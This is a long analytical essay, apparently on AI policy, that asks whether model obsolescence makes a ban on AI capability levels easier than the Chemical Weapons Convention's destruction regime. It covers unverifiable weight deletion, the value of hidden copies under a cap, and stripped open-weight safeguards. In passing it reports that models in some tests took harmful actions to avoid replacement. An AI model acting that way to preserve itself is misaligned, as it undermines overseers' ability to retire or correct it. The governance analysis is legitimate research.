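# Obsolescence of AI model weights and decay of chemical weapons: does ageing make a ban easier?

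## What ageing means for a chemical arsenal and for an AI model

Chemical weapons harm people with toxic chemicals. Most states have given them up under the Chemical Weapons Convention (CWC), a 1993 treaty in force since 1997. An AI model is a computer program whose behaviour depends on its weights, a very large set of numbers set by training. Nerve agent breaks down in its shell and the shell corrodes, and someone has to pay for guards in the meantime. A model's weights don't change, but within months a better model usually exists and fewer people want the old one. If governments decide to prohibit AI models of a given capability, would this kind of ageing make that easier or harder?

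Some writers on AI policy use chemical weapons controls as a model. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) presents the Chemical Weapons Convention as a working example of control over a technology with civilian uses, since the plants and precursor chemicals used to make chemical weapons also serve ordinary industry. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) likens controls on AI chips to the export controls that limit the spread of fissile material and chemical weapons. Other writers doubt the comparison. *The Tragedy of Productivity* (2025) contrasts chemical weapons, which require facilities that leave physical traces, with model weights, which anyone can copy instantly, and calls AI development "fundamentally unverifiable". *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) compares published weights to encryption rather than to centrifuges.

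"Fundamentally unverifiable" looks too strong a description of AI training. Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, estimates that training a frontier model (one of the most capable of its time) may take 10,000 or 100,000 GPUs, the chips that do the arithmetic. Most GPU computing power for AI sits in relatively few large data centres, which inspectors could find. The sceptics' case is stronger for a finished model, because it can run on a few GPUs.

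### What the chemical treaty forbids and requires

Before the CWC, the main treaty on chemical weapons was the Geneva Protocol of 1925, which banned their use but not their development or storage. Most governments read it as a promise not to strike first, so production and stockpiling continued, as Costanzi (2023) recounts in *The Chemical Weapons Convention Is Stronger Than You Think*. Under the CWC, member states may never develop, produce, acquire, stockpile, keep, transfer or use chemical weapons, make military preparations to use them, or help anyone else do any of these things (*Article I General Obligations*, US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site). They must also destroy the weapons they hold and their production plants.

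The verification annex of the *Chemical Weapons Convention* defines destruction as a process that turns the chemicals "in an essentially irreversible way" into something unfit for weapons. A state may not dump the stock at sea, bury it or burn it in an open pit. Inspectors from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which administers the treaty from The Hague, check each declared stock against what is there. They count munitions, attach seals and tags, take samples, monitor the storage site until the last item has left, and then confirm the destruction.

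The Chemical Weapons Convention gave states 10 years from its entry into force to destroy the most dangerous category of weapons and allowed no extension past 15 years, but the work took 26. Clapham and Hotchkiss (2025), who both work for the OPCW, report in *Preventing spread of chemical weapons in an era of rapid technological change* that 193 states now belong to the treaty and that the OPCW verified the destruction of the last declared weapon in July 2023. Costanzi puts the total destroyed at 72,304 metric tons and adds that some members, including Syria, appear to have kept undeclared stocks.

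Once a state has declared its chemical weapons, the treaty lets it do ordinary maintenance but not replace the agent or the munition bodies, so a declared arsenal mostly deteriorates while it awaits destruction. The rules are looser for very old weapons. Those made before 1925 count as toxic waste. Those made from 1925 to 1946 count as "old" only if they have deteriorated so far that they can't be used as weapons, and even then the owner must destroy them. According to the treaty text in the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site's *Old Chemical Weapons and Abandoned Chemical Weapons*, the OPCW's Executive Council may relax the deadline for such items. A shell from the 1960s doesn't meet the definition of "old", however badly it has corroded.

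The OPCW's secretariat reported in *Proposed Verification Measures for Old Chemical Weapons Produced Between 1925 and 1946* (2000) that, almost three years after the Chemical Weapons Convention took effect, member states still had not agreed on what made a chemical weapon unusable. They disagreed about how far bulk agent had to deteriorate and how small a quantity had to be to pose no risk. The secretariat could not close any of its 16 inspection reports on storage sites with weapons from 1925 to 1946. A laboratory can at least measure how much agent is left in a drum. There is no equally simple measurement for an outdated AI model, so governments would probably find it harder to agree on a legal definition of "too old to matter".

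### What a ban on a capability level would cover

Weights are the learnable parameters of a model. Training starts from more or less arbitrary numbers and repeatedly shows the model examples, adjusting every number slightly in the direction that would have improved the answer. When training stops, the numbers stay fixed. To run the model, a computer turns the user's input into numbers and calculates an output by multiplying and adding them with the weights. That one file of weights holds the result of everything the developer spent on chips, data and research. *AI Emergency Preparedness* (2024) singles weights out for protection because in some cases a thief could use the full model at a tiny fraction of the cost of training it.

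Barnett puts the size of the top open-weight models, whose weights anyone may download, at about one terabyte, which fits on an ordinary portable drive. Copies are exact, so the hundredth works as well as the first. Barnett concludes that a state that really had deleted a dangerous model might still be unable to prove it to its rivals, since no inspector can rule out another copy somewhere. The treaty can require the irreversible destruction of sarin and verify it, whereas the same requirement for weights would make sense but mostly couldn't be verified.

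A ban on AI models could name a particular model, but a slightly retrained version might then fall outside it. It could instead forbid a use, such as designing nerve agents, and leave the model itself lawful. Or it could prohibit all models of a given capability level, regardless of who trained them or when. That level would be defined by a list of tasks that a model can complete or help a person complete.

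Such definitions can be very broad. Barnett's "catastrophically dangerous" class includes systems that can directly cause catastrophic harm, systems that can substantially help develop such systems, and anything that somebody could modify into either. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, records proposals never to develop certain capability levels, which would imply an agreement with no end date.

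The CWC instead defines chemical weapons by purpose. Its "general purpose criterion", as Costanzi explains, treats any toxic chemical as a chemical weapon unless its owner intends it for something the treaty permits. The treaty therefore covers chemicals invented after 1993. Its lists of named chemicals mainly determine what must be declared and inspected, and the ban is not limited to them. A rule based on purpose has a weakness, seen in Syria, where chlorine stayed legal because of its many civilian uses, such as water treatment, and was used in most of the chemical attacks after 2013. A capability-level ban on AI would be stricter, since a model above the line would be unlawful even for a hospital that wanted it for drug research.

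It would also be harder to apply, because nobody can tell what a model is capable of by looking at its weights. Barnett's plan relies on a proxy for capability, a legal limit on the number of arithmetic operations in a training run (a compute threshold). This proxy becomes less accurate over time. Finke assumes a limit of this kind and notes that better data and algorithms would keep improving the models that stay under it.

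### Five things that "ageing" runs together

People who call an arsenal or a model old may mean any of five things: whether it is still intact (physical condition), what it can do (absolute capability), how that compares with the best models and defences of the day (relative capability), what it costs to keep, and what it would cost someone else to make another.

| | Nerve-agent shell | Set of model weights |
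|---|---|---|
| Physical condition | Worsens: the agent breaks down, the metal corrodes, some shells leak | Unchanged, and every copy is exact |
| Absolute capability | Falls as the agent loses strength | Stays the same, or rises when someone adds tools or further training |
| Relative capability | Changes slowly, mostly with protective equipment | Falls quickly beside newer models, less predictably beside defences |
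| Cost of keeping it | High and continuing: guards, monitoring, work on leaks | Close to nothing for the file; running the model takes chips and power |
| Cost for others to make it again | Falls slowly as equipment and know-how spread | Falls quickly as chips and algorithms improve |

Degradation here means that something works less well over time, regardless of how well the alternatives work. Obsolescence means that it loses value because something better exists, even though it hasn't changed. A chemical arsenal ages mainly by degrading, and model weights age only by becoming obsolete.

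Business writing tends to blur obsolescence and decay. *Scrapyard AI* (2026) describes a "decay rate of utility" for frontier models that is often faster than the write-off of the hardware they need, and treats every model before OpenAI's GPT-5 series as utterly obsolete. That may be fair as a remark about customers, but the weights of GPT-3 can still do what they did in 2020, and a ban on a capability level concerns what a model can do, whether or not anyone would still pay for it.

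A shell's physical condition and its absolute capability often decline together, so they can look like the same thing. But when a shell leaks, the agent left inside may be as deadly as ever, and the people who guard it are in more danger than before. A model's original weight file never changes, yet a "post-training enhancement" (any later addition, such as fine-tuning, access to tools or longer reasoning) can increase what someone gets out of it.

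The last row of the table also changes over time for chemicals. Clapham and Hotchkiss relay a warning from the OPCW's scientific advisers that the technical barriers are falling because equipment is getting cheaper, 3D printing might let someone get round export controls on it, and AI tools can propose synthesis routes. Still, nobody expects the price of a nerve-agent plant to fall as sharply as that of a given AI model.

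### The access effect and the performance effect

Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, give that collapse a simple mathematical form. Let *i* be the money a developer spends on computation for training, and *p* the performance of the resulting model, meaning a hard measure such as accuracy on a test. The money first buys a number of operations, *b* = *f*ₕ(*i*), where *f*ₕ depends on the price of chips. The operations then buy performance, *p* = *f*ₐ(*b*), where *f*ₐ is algorithmic efficiency, or how good a model a given amount of computation yields. Putting the two steps together gives

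$$p = f_c(i) = f_a(f_h(i))$$

Chips and algorithms both improve, so the function itself changes from one period *t* to the next:

$$f_c^{\,t+1}(i) > f_c^{\,t}(i)$$

On a graph of performance against investment, the whole curve moves up and to the left. The leftward shift is the access effect, meaning that a given level of performance costs less than it used to. The upward shift is the performance effect, meaning that a given budget buys more performance.

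In 2017 it cost over $1,000 to train a program to classify the pictures in ImageNet, a standard test collection, with 93% accuracy. By 2021 it cost $5. This drop in cost, by a factor of more than 200 in four years, is the access effect. The performance effect is the accuracy a developer would have gained by still spending $1,000 in 2021, which is seven points at most, since accuracy stops at 100%. Pilz and colleagues call such a limit a performance ceiling. Near a ceiling, smaller developers catch up with larger ones, and an old model stops going out of date because there is little left to improve.

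A ban would target what a model can do, which is different from its measured performance. A language model's score at predicting the next word climbs smoothly, while its ability to solve coding problems may appear rather suddenly. So Pilz and colleagues imagine a "Capability X" that a model gains once its performance passes some level. At first nobody can afford to reach it. As efficiency improves, the largest investor gets there, then a middling company, and eventually an individual. By then the largest investor has moved on to something better. The basic version assumes that everyone's spending stays constant, that everyone shares equally in the efficiency gains, and that people can use only the models they train themselves. The paper later relaxes all three assumptions. The last matters most for a ban, since anyone who obtains published or stolen weights gets Capability X without a training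 run.

Obsolescence is partly the performance effect as the owner of an old model experiences it, and one improvement in efficiency both dates the old model and makes it cheaper to rebuild. But the frontier also advances because the leaders spend more. Pilz and colleagues cite a thirtyfold rise in AI companies' investment between 2013 and 2021. Extra spending makes last year's model obsolete without making it any cheaper to reproduce. How fast models go out of date is therefore a poor guide to how fast others can rebuild a banned one, and it is the speed of rebuilding that an enforcer has to worry about. (Estimates of that speed vary enormously; Barnett's range for the yearly fall in the computation needed runs from threefold to sixtyfold.)

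There are three views of how ageing affects a ban. One is that obsolescence makes a ban easier, because owners are most willing to give up what has lost its value to them. The opposite view is that it makes a ban harder, because an outdated model can still do everything it could when it was new, is very easy to hide, and gets cheaper for others to rebuild every year. The third is that setting the prohibited level permanently is a mistake, and that the legal limit should move as models improve.

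## The case that obsolescence makes a ban easier

There are four arguments that ageing makes a ban easier. Owners of an outdated model have little reason to fight for it. A stolen or hidden copy soon loses its advantage. A ban that merely delays a dangerous capability still gives everyone else time to prepare. And whoever has the newest models can use them to defend against older ones. Someone could accept one of these arguments and reject the rest, but all four depend on models going out of date quickly.

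### How quickly newer models overtake older ones

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, combines more than 50 tests into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. Its researchers took every model that set a record on the index at release and counted the days until the next one did. GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, led for 352 days. The seventeen models that led after it, up to June 2026, did so for a median of about seven weeks. OpenAI's o1 led the longest of these, at 98 days.

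These figures make turnover look a little faster than it is. Epoch counts any increase as a change of leader, even one well within the margin of error, and says that several leads would be moderately longer if it counted only clear differences. It also recalculates old scores as it adds tests. Its first calculation put OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro narrowly ahead of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 in June 2026. With data from 1 September, Fable 5 was narrowly ahead instead, and no model released by mid-August had beaten it, which gives it a lead of at least nine weeks.

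For a ban, how fast the whole frontier rises matters more than which model leads. The best score has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI introduced "reasoning" models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Models without this ability improved by only 6 points a year. At the faster rate, a model one point behind the leader is less than a month out of date, so it's hardly obsolete. A model that led a year ago is about 14 points behind, which is more than the 11 points between GPT-4 and GPT-4.5, released almost two years later.

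The best open-weight models, which anyone can download, have trailed the best closed ones by about four months since January 2026, according to the June issue of Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026). The gap is slightly wider than it was in October 2025.

The cost of training a model to a given capability has also fallen quickly, although the figures that Pilz and colleagues collected are from 2022 or earlier. Training GPT-3 cost at least $4.6 million in 2020, and two years later the company Mosaic claimed to match its performance for a tenth of the price. In image recognition, better algorithms halved the computation needed for a given accuracy every nine months between 2012 and 2022. The computation that chips provide per dollar doubled about every two years. Together, the two trends cut the cost about 3.5-fold each year. Image recognition is a narrow task, so this is only a rough guide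 to today's language models.

### Owners give up what they no longer need

This argument assumes that an owner values a model by comparison with the alternatives, that the owner already has something better, and that the ban leaves the better model alone. If so, giving up the old model costs little more than moving some customers to its replacement. (The same reasoning could explain why states gave up chemical weapons, if these had already lost their military value.)

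Developers regularly retire old models without any law requiring it. Anthropic says in its *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (2025) that the cost and complexity of keeping models available rise roughly in line with the number it serves, so it has to retire old ones to make room for new ones. In September 2025, OpenAI announced that it would withdraw several versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which it described in its *Deprecations* as models with declining usage.

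The table compares how long four models led Epoch's index with how long their developers kept offering them through an API, the interface that other companies' software uses. The dates come from OpenAI's notices and Anthropic's *Model deprecations*.

| Model | Released | Days at the top | Withdrawal from the API | Time in service |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, original version | March 2023 | 352 | 26 March 2026 | 36 months |
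| Claude 3 Opus | February 2024 | about 40 | 5 January 2026 | 22 months |
| o1 | December 2024 | 98 | 23 October 2026 | 22 months |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 61 | 11 December 2026 | 16 months |

None of these developers retired a model as soon as another beat it. GPT-5 led for two months, and OpenAI scheduled another 14 months of service. Anthropic retired Claude Opus 4.1 exactly a year after releasing it, and for its current models it generally sets the earliest retirement date a year after release. So developers are ready to retire a model after something more like one to three years than seven weeks. Even then, some customers object because they have built software around the old model or prefer it.

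The argument's weak assumption is that a ban leaves the better model alone. A ban on a capability level covers every model that can do the listed tasks, which usually includes the replacement. If governments set the line at a level that the whole industry has passed, they outlaw the industry's current products, and developers will resist as hard as they can. The argument does work if the ban covers only particular old models, if it exempts licensed developers, or if developers can build new models that are better at everything except the dangerous task. In each case, the ban is weaker than one on the capability itself.

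### Withdrawal is not destruction

Requests to a retired Anthropic model fail, but the company keeps the weights. In November 2025 Anthropic promised to preserve the weights of every model it has released to the public, and of any model it uses heavily inside the company from then on, for at least as long as the company exists. Anthropic says it wants to be able to make past models available again, and it calls the promise a "small and low-cost first step".

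A retired model can remain available to some users. Anthropic retired Claude Opus 3 (listed in the table as Claude 3 Opus) on 5 January 2026 but kept it available to all paying users of its chat service and to developers who ask for it, according to the company's *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3*. Anthropic hasn't promised the same for every model.

OpenAI also withdraws models in stages. It announced that GPT-4o would leave ChatGPT on 13 February 2026, but gave 14 January 2027 as the date when the last general-purpose versions would leave the API. Some customers may be able to keep using a model after its shutdown date by paying for dedicated computing capacity. OpenAI's schedule doesn't cover what happens to the weights, but the company would need to keep a model's weights to sell continued access to it.

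For open-weight models, developers have little control even over withdrawal. Meta or DeepSeek can stop hosting an old model, but copies already downloaded keep working. Pilz and colleagues therefore consider the release of weights irreversible.

A developer that withdraws a model can use the freed chips for one that earns more. Deleting the weights as well would save almost nothing, whereas destroying corroding shells saves their owner the cost of guards and monitoring. Developers can also have reasons besides commercial value to keep a model. Anthropic wants to study past models and to serve users who are attached to them. In some of its tests, models facing replacement took harmful actions to avoid it, and the company hopes that preserving weights will make retirement less alarming to models. It also thinks, more speculatively, that models might have interests of their own.

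Obsolescence makes it easier to ban the sale of an old model than to ban its existence. Developers already stop offering models once newer ones overtake them, so a government request to do so would not change what they do. An order to delete the weights would be new, and obeying it would require Anthropic to break its public promise to keep them.

### A stolen copy loses its edge

A thief who copies a model's weights does not get the owner's later improvements, so the copy falls behind the owner's newest models. At the recent rate, it falls behind by about 14 points a year on Epoch's index. A government that secretly keeps a model it has agreed to give up is in much the same position if other countries are still allowed to develop better ones, so the hidden model is worth less to it each year.

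If this is right, a ban can be worth having even if inspectors miss some hidden copies, as long as they make cheating unattractive. An advantage that fades within a year or two is little reason to risk getting caught. Developers could also concentrate their security on recent models.

Falling training costs also make older models much less attractive to steal, because nobody should spend more on stealing a model than it would cost to train an equivalent one. If a model cost $100 million to train and the cost falls 3.5-fold a year, training an equivalent costs about $8 million after two years.

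This argument holds only if the thief wants to be ahead of somebody. That's plausible for a rival company, or for a government that worries about another country's military. But a group that wants help with a nerve agent only needs a model that is good enough, even if better ones exist. The falling price also helps that group, since after a few years it may not need to steal anything. Old models still need security too, because Anthropic has promised to keep the weights of every released model for as long as the company exists.

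### Restraint buys time

A ban might be worth having even if everyone expects it to fail eventually. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) recommends controlling computing power because large concentrations of chips are easy to detect and measure, sellers can refuse to supply them, and few companies make them. Trained models, data and algorithms are easy to share and hard to control. But the paper lists progress in algorithms and hardware as an obstacle, since it reduces the number of chips needed for a given capability. It also recommends exempting small-scale computing, partly to protect privacy, so a capability that once needed a huge data centre will fall outside the controls when it needs only a small one. Such controls mostly delay the spread of a capability and do much less to prevent it.

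The length of the delay is easy to estimate in a simple case. Let *C* be the computation needed when the capability first appears, *g* the factor by which that amount falls each year, and *A* the most computation that anyone outside the controls can get. The capability stays out of their reach for

$$t = \frac{\ln(C/A)}{\ln g}$$

years. Suppose outsiders can gather a thousandth of the original computation. At the low end of Barnett's range for *g*, a threefold fall each year, the controls last a little over six years. At the high end, sixtyfold, they last about 20 months. Tightening the controls so that outsiders can get only half as much computation adds between two and eight months. Published or stolen weights would end the delay at once.

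A delay is only useful if people use the time. In *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI*, Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) argue that controls on which systems companies build and who gets them become less feasible as the number of developers grows, and that they block good uses along with bad ones. They want governments to also work on reducing the harm a capability does once it has spread.

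### Adaptation buffers

In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* (2025), the AI policy researcher Helen Toner connects the delay to specific preparations. She was responding to a proposal by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang to keep AI that could be misused away from malicious actors by tracking chips, locking down weights and building safeguards into models. Toner agrees that AI could soon make mass-casualty attacks much easier, that some people will try to carry them out, and that a single success could be catastrophic. But she does not think the answer is to keep such people away from these models indefinitely.

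Toner distinguishes between frontier targets and fixed-capability targets. A policy with a frontier target follows the most advanced systems, which always need enormous computing clusters, so controls on chips can work. A policy with a fixed-capability target tries to stop people from getting a particular ability, such as helping a novice engineer smallpox in a garage, and that ability gets cheaper every year. She compares this to a world where the amount of uranium needed for a small nuclear weapon kept shrinking. At first, inspectors could watch the enrichment plants, but eventually they would have to watch anyone with a large plot of land, because soil naturally contains traces of uranium. The controls would become more invasive and less effective. For AI, she says, a task that needed a world-class cluster can often run on a good gaming chip only a couple of years later.

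She proposes instead treating the gap between the best models and the widely available ones as an "adaptation buffer", a limited period in which people know what bad actors will soon be able to do and can prepare for it. For cyberattacks, she suggests helping operators of critical infrastructure rework their security, building new defensive software with the best models, and planning for recovery after a major attack. For biological attacks, her suggestions include screening orders for synthetic DNA, investing in broad-spectrum antivirals and a universal flu vaccine, stockpiling protective equipment and improving disease monitoring. She says she isn't an expert in either field and means these only as illustrations.

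Toner describes two ways to lengthen the buffer. The first is to delay its end, and she supports limited restrictions for this purpose, such as the current practice of keeping the most advanced models private while open equivalents follow months or years later. The second is to start preparing sooner by forecasting dangerous capabilities more accurately. For example, AI companies have begun trials that measure how much their models help people make biological weapons. OpenAI had already reported that its models were close to meaningfully helping novices create known biological threats, and Toner concluded that the buffer for that capability had begun.

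Epoch's lag of about four months is for models that someone can download and run on rented data-centre chips, while Toner's couple of years is for a model that runs at home. Epoch's figure also covers general ability, so the lag for a particular dangerous skill could be different. A four-month buffer would be enough to fix many known software flaws, but it's far too short to develop a vaccine platform or rebuild the security of a national power grid. If the shorter figure is the relevant one, Toner's strategy needs restrictions that last longer than today's informal ones, and a temporary ban on releasing models above some level could help.

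It's less clear that a ban on building such models would help. Toner's buffer depends on somebody having the capability, or at least seeing it coming, before everybody else does. If nobody is allowed to build the model, defenders get less warning and no new tool. Meanwhile the cost of building it keeps falling, so by the time the ban fails, many groups may be able to build it at once and the buffer will be shorter.

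She doesn't claim adaptation is sure to work. The preparations may prove too hard to carry out in time, several threats may arrive together, or someone may discover a technique that suddenly makes models already in circulation much better at hacking. She also leaves out the risk that AI systems escape human control, since people have no experience of adapting to that.

### Newer models as a defence against older ones

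Developers with the most computing power will probably still be ahead when a dangerous capability spreads. They may stay well ahead, since they invest more and keep some of their improvements secret. Pilz and colleagues suggest that these developers use their better models to protect people. The standard example is a security tool that finds flaws in software before attackers with weaker models can exploit them.

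Something like this happened in 2026. In April, Anthropic announced that its Claude Mythos Preview model could find software vulnerabilities on its own, and that partners in a programme called Project Glasswing were already using it to find and fix flaws before the model's public release. In June, 21 notable organisations disclosed about 1,500 flaws of high or critical severity, more than 3.5 times the monthly record before Mythos, according to the July issue of Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026). Anthropic deprecated Mythos Preview on 9 June, about two months after the announcement, so the partners had moved to the next generation of model before most of the world had used the first.

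This is good evidence that a developer can give defenders a head start. It's weaker evidence that defenders end up better off, because a flaw stays on each computer until someone writes a patch and the user installs it. In the meantime, the disclosure shows attackers where to look, so a spike in disclosures could make things worse for organisations that are slow to update.

Toner thinks that using newer models against older ones can work to some extent in some cases, but she treats it as one part of an adaptation buffer and doesn't think it justifies trying to stop the spread of models altogether. Pilz and colleagues expect this approach to fail in some areas, and name biotechnology as one where attackers may have such an advantage that even much better models don't protect people. They want governments to watch for such capabilities and prepare ways to restrict them early.

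### What has to be true for the view to hold

Models go out of date only while newer ones keep getting better. They are improving fast now, but if governments strictly limited everyone to a fixed level of capability, the best permitted model would stop improving, and a hidden model above that level would keep its advantage for as long as the ban lasted. The argument that obsolescence makes a ban easier is therefore stronger for a ban on release or possession by most people than for one that also binds the leading developers.

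Defenders also need the newer models in time to use them. Project Glasswing gave early access to selected partners. A small water company or a hospital in a poor country may get the same tools much later and may lack the staff to use them, and attackers can choose the weakest target. A ban that requires defenders to give up their best models along with everyone else would remove the protection those models provide.

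The view also requires that the harm a model can do depends on how it compares with other models. That is largely true of commercial competition, and partly true of hacking, where a target with better tools can fix the vulnerability first. It looks much less true of disease. If an old model can help someone make smallpox, a better model in another company's data centre protects nobody until people have used it to produce a vaccine or treatment and delivered it to those who need it.

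## The case that obsolescence makes a ban harder

Governments would ban a capability level because of what models at that level can do, so a model that can help someone make a dangerous virus doesn't become acceptable when a better one replaces it. The older model may also become easier to steal, since a company with limited security staff will probably assign them to the newest model, where the commercial secrets are. That is a sensible defence against rival companies, but it leaves the older model's weights less well guarded every year.

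Withdrawal helps when the developer runs the model on its own computers. Anthropic disclosed in September 2026 that people had used its Claude models in ways that could support biological weapons development, and it banned and reported the accounts. It could do this because the requests passed through its system. An open-weight model runs on the user's hardware, where the developer can't see the requests and users can strip out the safeguards. Justin Cappos, a cybersecurity professor, calls those safeguards "effectively meaningless" in CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight*.

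One reply is that a model's danger also depends on the defences against it. In July 2026 more than 70 companies, including Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, urged policymakers not to prohibit open-weight models, arguing that defenders need models comparable to those attackers use. For example, after OpenAI's agents broke into the servers of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, the company used open-weight models to help investigate because the safeguards on closed models misidentified the work as an attack, CBS News reports.

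Some of the signatories release open-weight models themselves, and their argument, like the one for using newer models as a defence, is stronger for hacking than for disease. If danger depends on the balance between attackers and defenders, a ban that only defenders obey makes every surviving copy of an old model more dangerous.

### Keeping the weights costs almost nothing

The owner of a corroding shell pays for every year of delay in destroying it, but storing model weights costs so little that the expense can't influence the owner's decision about whether to destroy them. For example, an owner might want to keep a one-terabyte model, about the size of the largest open-weight models, for ten years. The prices below are round assumptions.

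| Method | Assumed price | One copy for ten years | Three copies for ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud storage | $25 per terabyte per month | $3,000 | $9,000 |
| Portable drives, replaced every 30 months | $100 per drive | $400 | $1,200 |

Copying model weights takes little time. A terabyte is eight trillion bits, so a connection that carries a billion bits per second transfers it in about two and a quarter hours.

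The assumed prices could be badly wrong without affecting the conclusion. If cloud storage cost ten times as much, three copies would cost $90,000 over the decade. GPT-4 reportedly cost up to $100 million to train, according to Pilz and colleagues, so storage would still cost less than a thousandth as much as training. Running a model for customers is expensive, but an owner can keep the option of using it without running it.

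A law can push owners to delete old weights when storage bills don't, and there is a precedent. In 2019 the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, accused the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica of harvesting Facebook users' data by deception. It ordered the company to delete the data and any algorithms it had derived from them. *The Deletion Remedy* (Wilf-Townsend, 2025) describes similar orders against the pharmacy chain Rite Aid, the company formerly known as Weight Watchers, and a photo app that had trained face recognition on its users' pictures. A 2023 order against the camera maker Ring made an exception where deletion was "technically infeasible".

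No court had ruled on model deletion orders when Wilf-Townsend wrote, and he thinks they could become grossly disproportionate. Under the FTC's usual wording, a model must be deleted if any fraction of its training data was unlawful, even if that fraction added nothing to the model's value. He wants judges to weigh the owner's culpability, the hardship to each side and the alternatives. On that test, a deletion order may be easier to obtain for an outdated model than for a current one, because the owner loses less.

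Obsolescence doesn't make a deletion order easier to check. Fox Rothschild's *FTC consent order provides insight on conspicuous disclosure* describes an order under which a company that keeps data for a court case must later swear, under penalty of perjury, that it has deleted the data. That may be enough for a company whose managers fear prosecution, but one government can't threaten to prosecute another for perjury.

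### Nobody can yet prove that a model is gone

Inspectors can't rule out that another copy of a model exists somewhere. Undeclared chemical stocks pose the same problem, but a hidden stock of nerve agent needs containers, a building and people to look after it.

Barnett points out that ordinary training produces many copies of a model's weights in many places. Developers train a frontier model on thousands of chips at once, with many instances of the weights spread across them, and save frequent snapshots (called checkpoints) in case something goes wrong. A late checkpoint may be nearly as capable as the finished model, so destroying only the final version wouldn't achieve much. Even tamper-proof records of the whole training run would not prove that every copy had been destroyed, because a copy might exist outside the records, and the developer is in the best position to make one. Barnett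 calls verifiable deletion of model weights "an unsolved problem".

Model weights would be harder to inspect for than missiles, because a drive holding a terabyte of them fits in a coat pocket. Governments that distrust each other have checked for banned missiles by inspecting large containers. *If you can't trust, then verify*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes how American inspectors spent two decades outside a Russian missile factory, where they could X-ray any container big enough to hold a banned missile. Russian inspectors did the same in Utah.

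If nobody can confirm that a model is gone, governments have to stop people from running it (inference). This is far harder than controlling training, because running a model takes far fewer chips. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), a detailed proposal for limiting training, would forbid anyone to keep more than the equivalent of 16 H100s, a common type of AI chip, outside monitored facilities. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. Each has 80 gigabytes of memory, so together they can hold about 1.3 terabytes. An unmonitored cluster could therefore run a one-terabyte model, which is as large as today's largest open-weight models.

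To control inference, inspectors would have to watch even small clusters, or confirm that every chip ran only approved models. Barnett thinks that containing a dangerous model this way could be prohibitively difficult, and that not training it would be far easier. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025), which he co-wrote, also recommends not training such models. It lists measures that might limit the damage in future, such as models that run only on particular hardware and models that nobody can retrain for dangerous tasks.

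One reply is that governments could leave a model where it is and guard it. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, suggest keeping the weights inside one data centre under strong security and close monitoring by inspectors. They also expect interviews and whistleblower programmes to work well, since these have a long record in other fields and can expose many kinds of violation. Most of their technical methods need years of further research, but physical access for inspectors can often take their place. Guarding a model in place looks workable if it has never left its developer, but if the model is several years old, inspectors would also have to trust that no copy had left before they arrived.

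Another reply is that governments don't need certainty. During the nuclear test-ban talks of 1963, seismographs could not always tell an underground test from an earthquake, and the two sides disagreed about how many inspections would make up for it. An article in War on the Rocks, an online defence magazine, argues that each side's number was a political judgement about how much doubt to accept, and recommends that designers of AI limits study the episode. The governments never agreed on a number, and the treaty they signed that year left out underground tests. An AI treaty modelled on it would cover large training runs, which inspectors can see, but not the possession of finished weights, so it would do nothing about models that already exist.

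### How governments lose the option of restraint

The deletion problem is part of a wider argument. Barnett asks whether governments that one day decide further AI development is too dangerous will still be able to stop it. He imagines a system that prohibits training runs above a compute threshold, gathers AI chips into monitored data centres, restricts research that would undermine the threshold, and lets states inspect one another. He then lists 15 developments that would make this system much harder or impossible, and judges how difficult each would be to reverse.

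| Area | What could go wrong | How hard to reverse |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | Governments can't find the existing chips or track new ones | Difficult |
| Chips | Owners defeat the monitoring | Reversible |
| Training limits | Developers train across many small sites, or restrictions on research fail | Difficult |
| Training limits | Algorithms keep improving, or a new method needs far less computation | Almost impossible |
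| Dangerous models | Someone trains one, releases one, or releases one that can operate and spread without people | Almost impossible |
| Politics | Society comes to depend on AI, or power shifts between states | Difficult |
| Politics | AI companies gain influence, states refuse inspection, or nobody enforces the rules | Reversible |

Five of the 15 are almost impossible to reverse, and two of those five (better algorithms and new methods) also make existing models obsolete. The same progress that makes an owner care less about an old model also uses up governments' chance to control the next one.

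Barnett adds that nobody knows where the point of no return is. Governments can't tell how many untracked chips would be too many, and developers don't know what a model will be able to do before they train it. So he advises governments to act early by locating AI chips, keeping chip manufacturing concentrated in a few places, developing ways to monitor chips, requiring developers to report what their models can do, and starting talks between the United States and China. None of these steps would stop AI development, and he considers their cost fairly small.

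The ratings are one researcher's judgement. Barnett works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which published the proposal for a halt by Scher and colleagues, and is a co-author of that proposal. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that a halt would give up useful AI capabilities and the American lead, impose costs on industry and financial markets, and create some risk of authoritarian abuse. A government that doubts the danger could reasonably reject a halt for those reasons. The table may also make the politics look easier than they are. A state's refusal to admit inspectors is reversible in principle, but Scher and colleagues admit that the political will for their agreement doesn't exist.

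### A cap makes hidden weights more valuable

A hidden copy can't go out of date if a cap stops better models from appearing. The argument below is inferred from that fact and extends the model of Pilz and colleagues, who discuss natural limits on performance but not legal ones.

Let *h* be the capability of a model that a government has secretly kept, and *F*(*t*) the capability of the best model that anyone else has at time *t*. The secret model's lead is

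$$A(t) = h - F(t)$$

Without a ban, *F* keeps rising. At the recent rate of 14 points a year on Epoch's index, a five-point lead disappears in a little over four months. Now suppose that a treaty bans every model above a level *L*, where *L* is below *h*, and everyone else complies. *F*(*t*) can't go above *L*, so

$$A(t) \ge h - L$$

for as long as the treaty holds.

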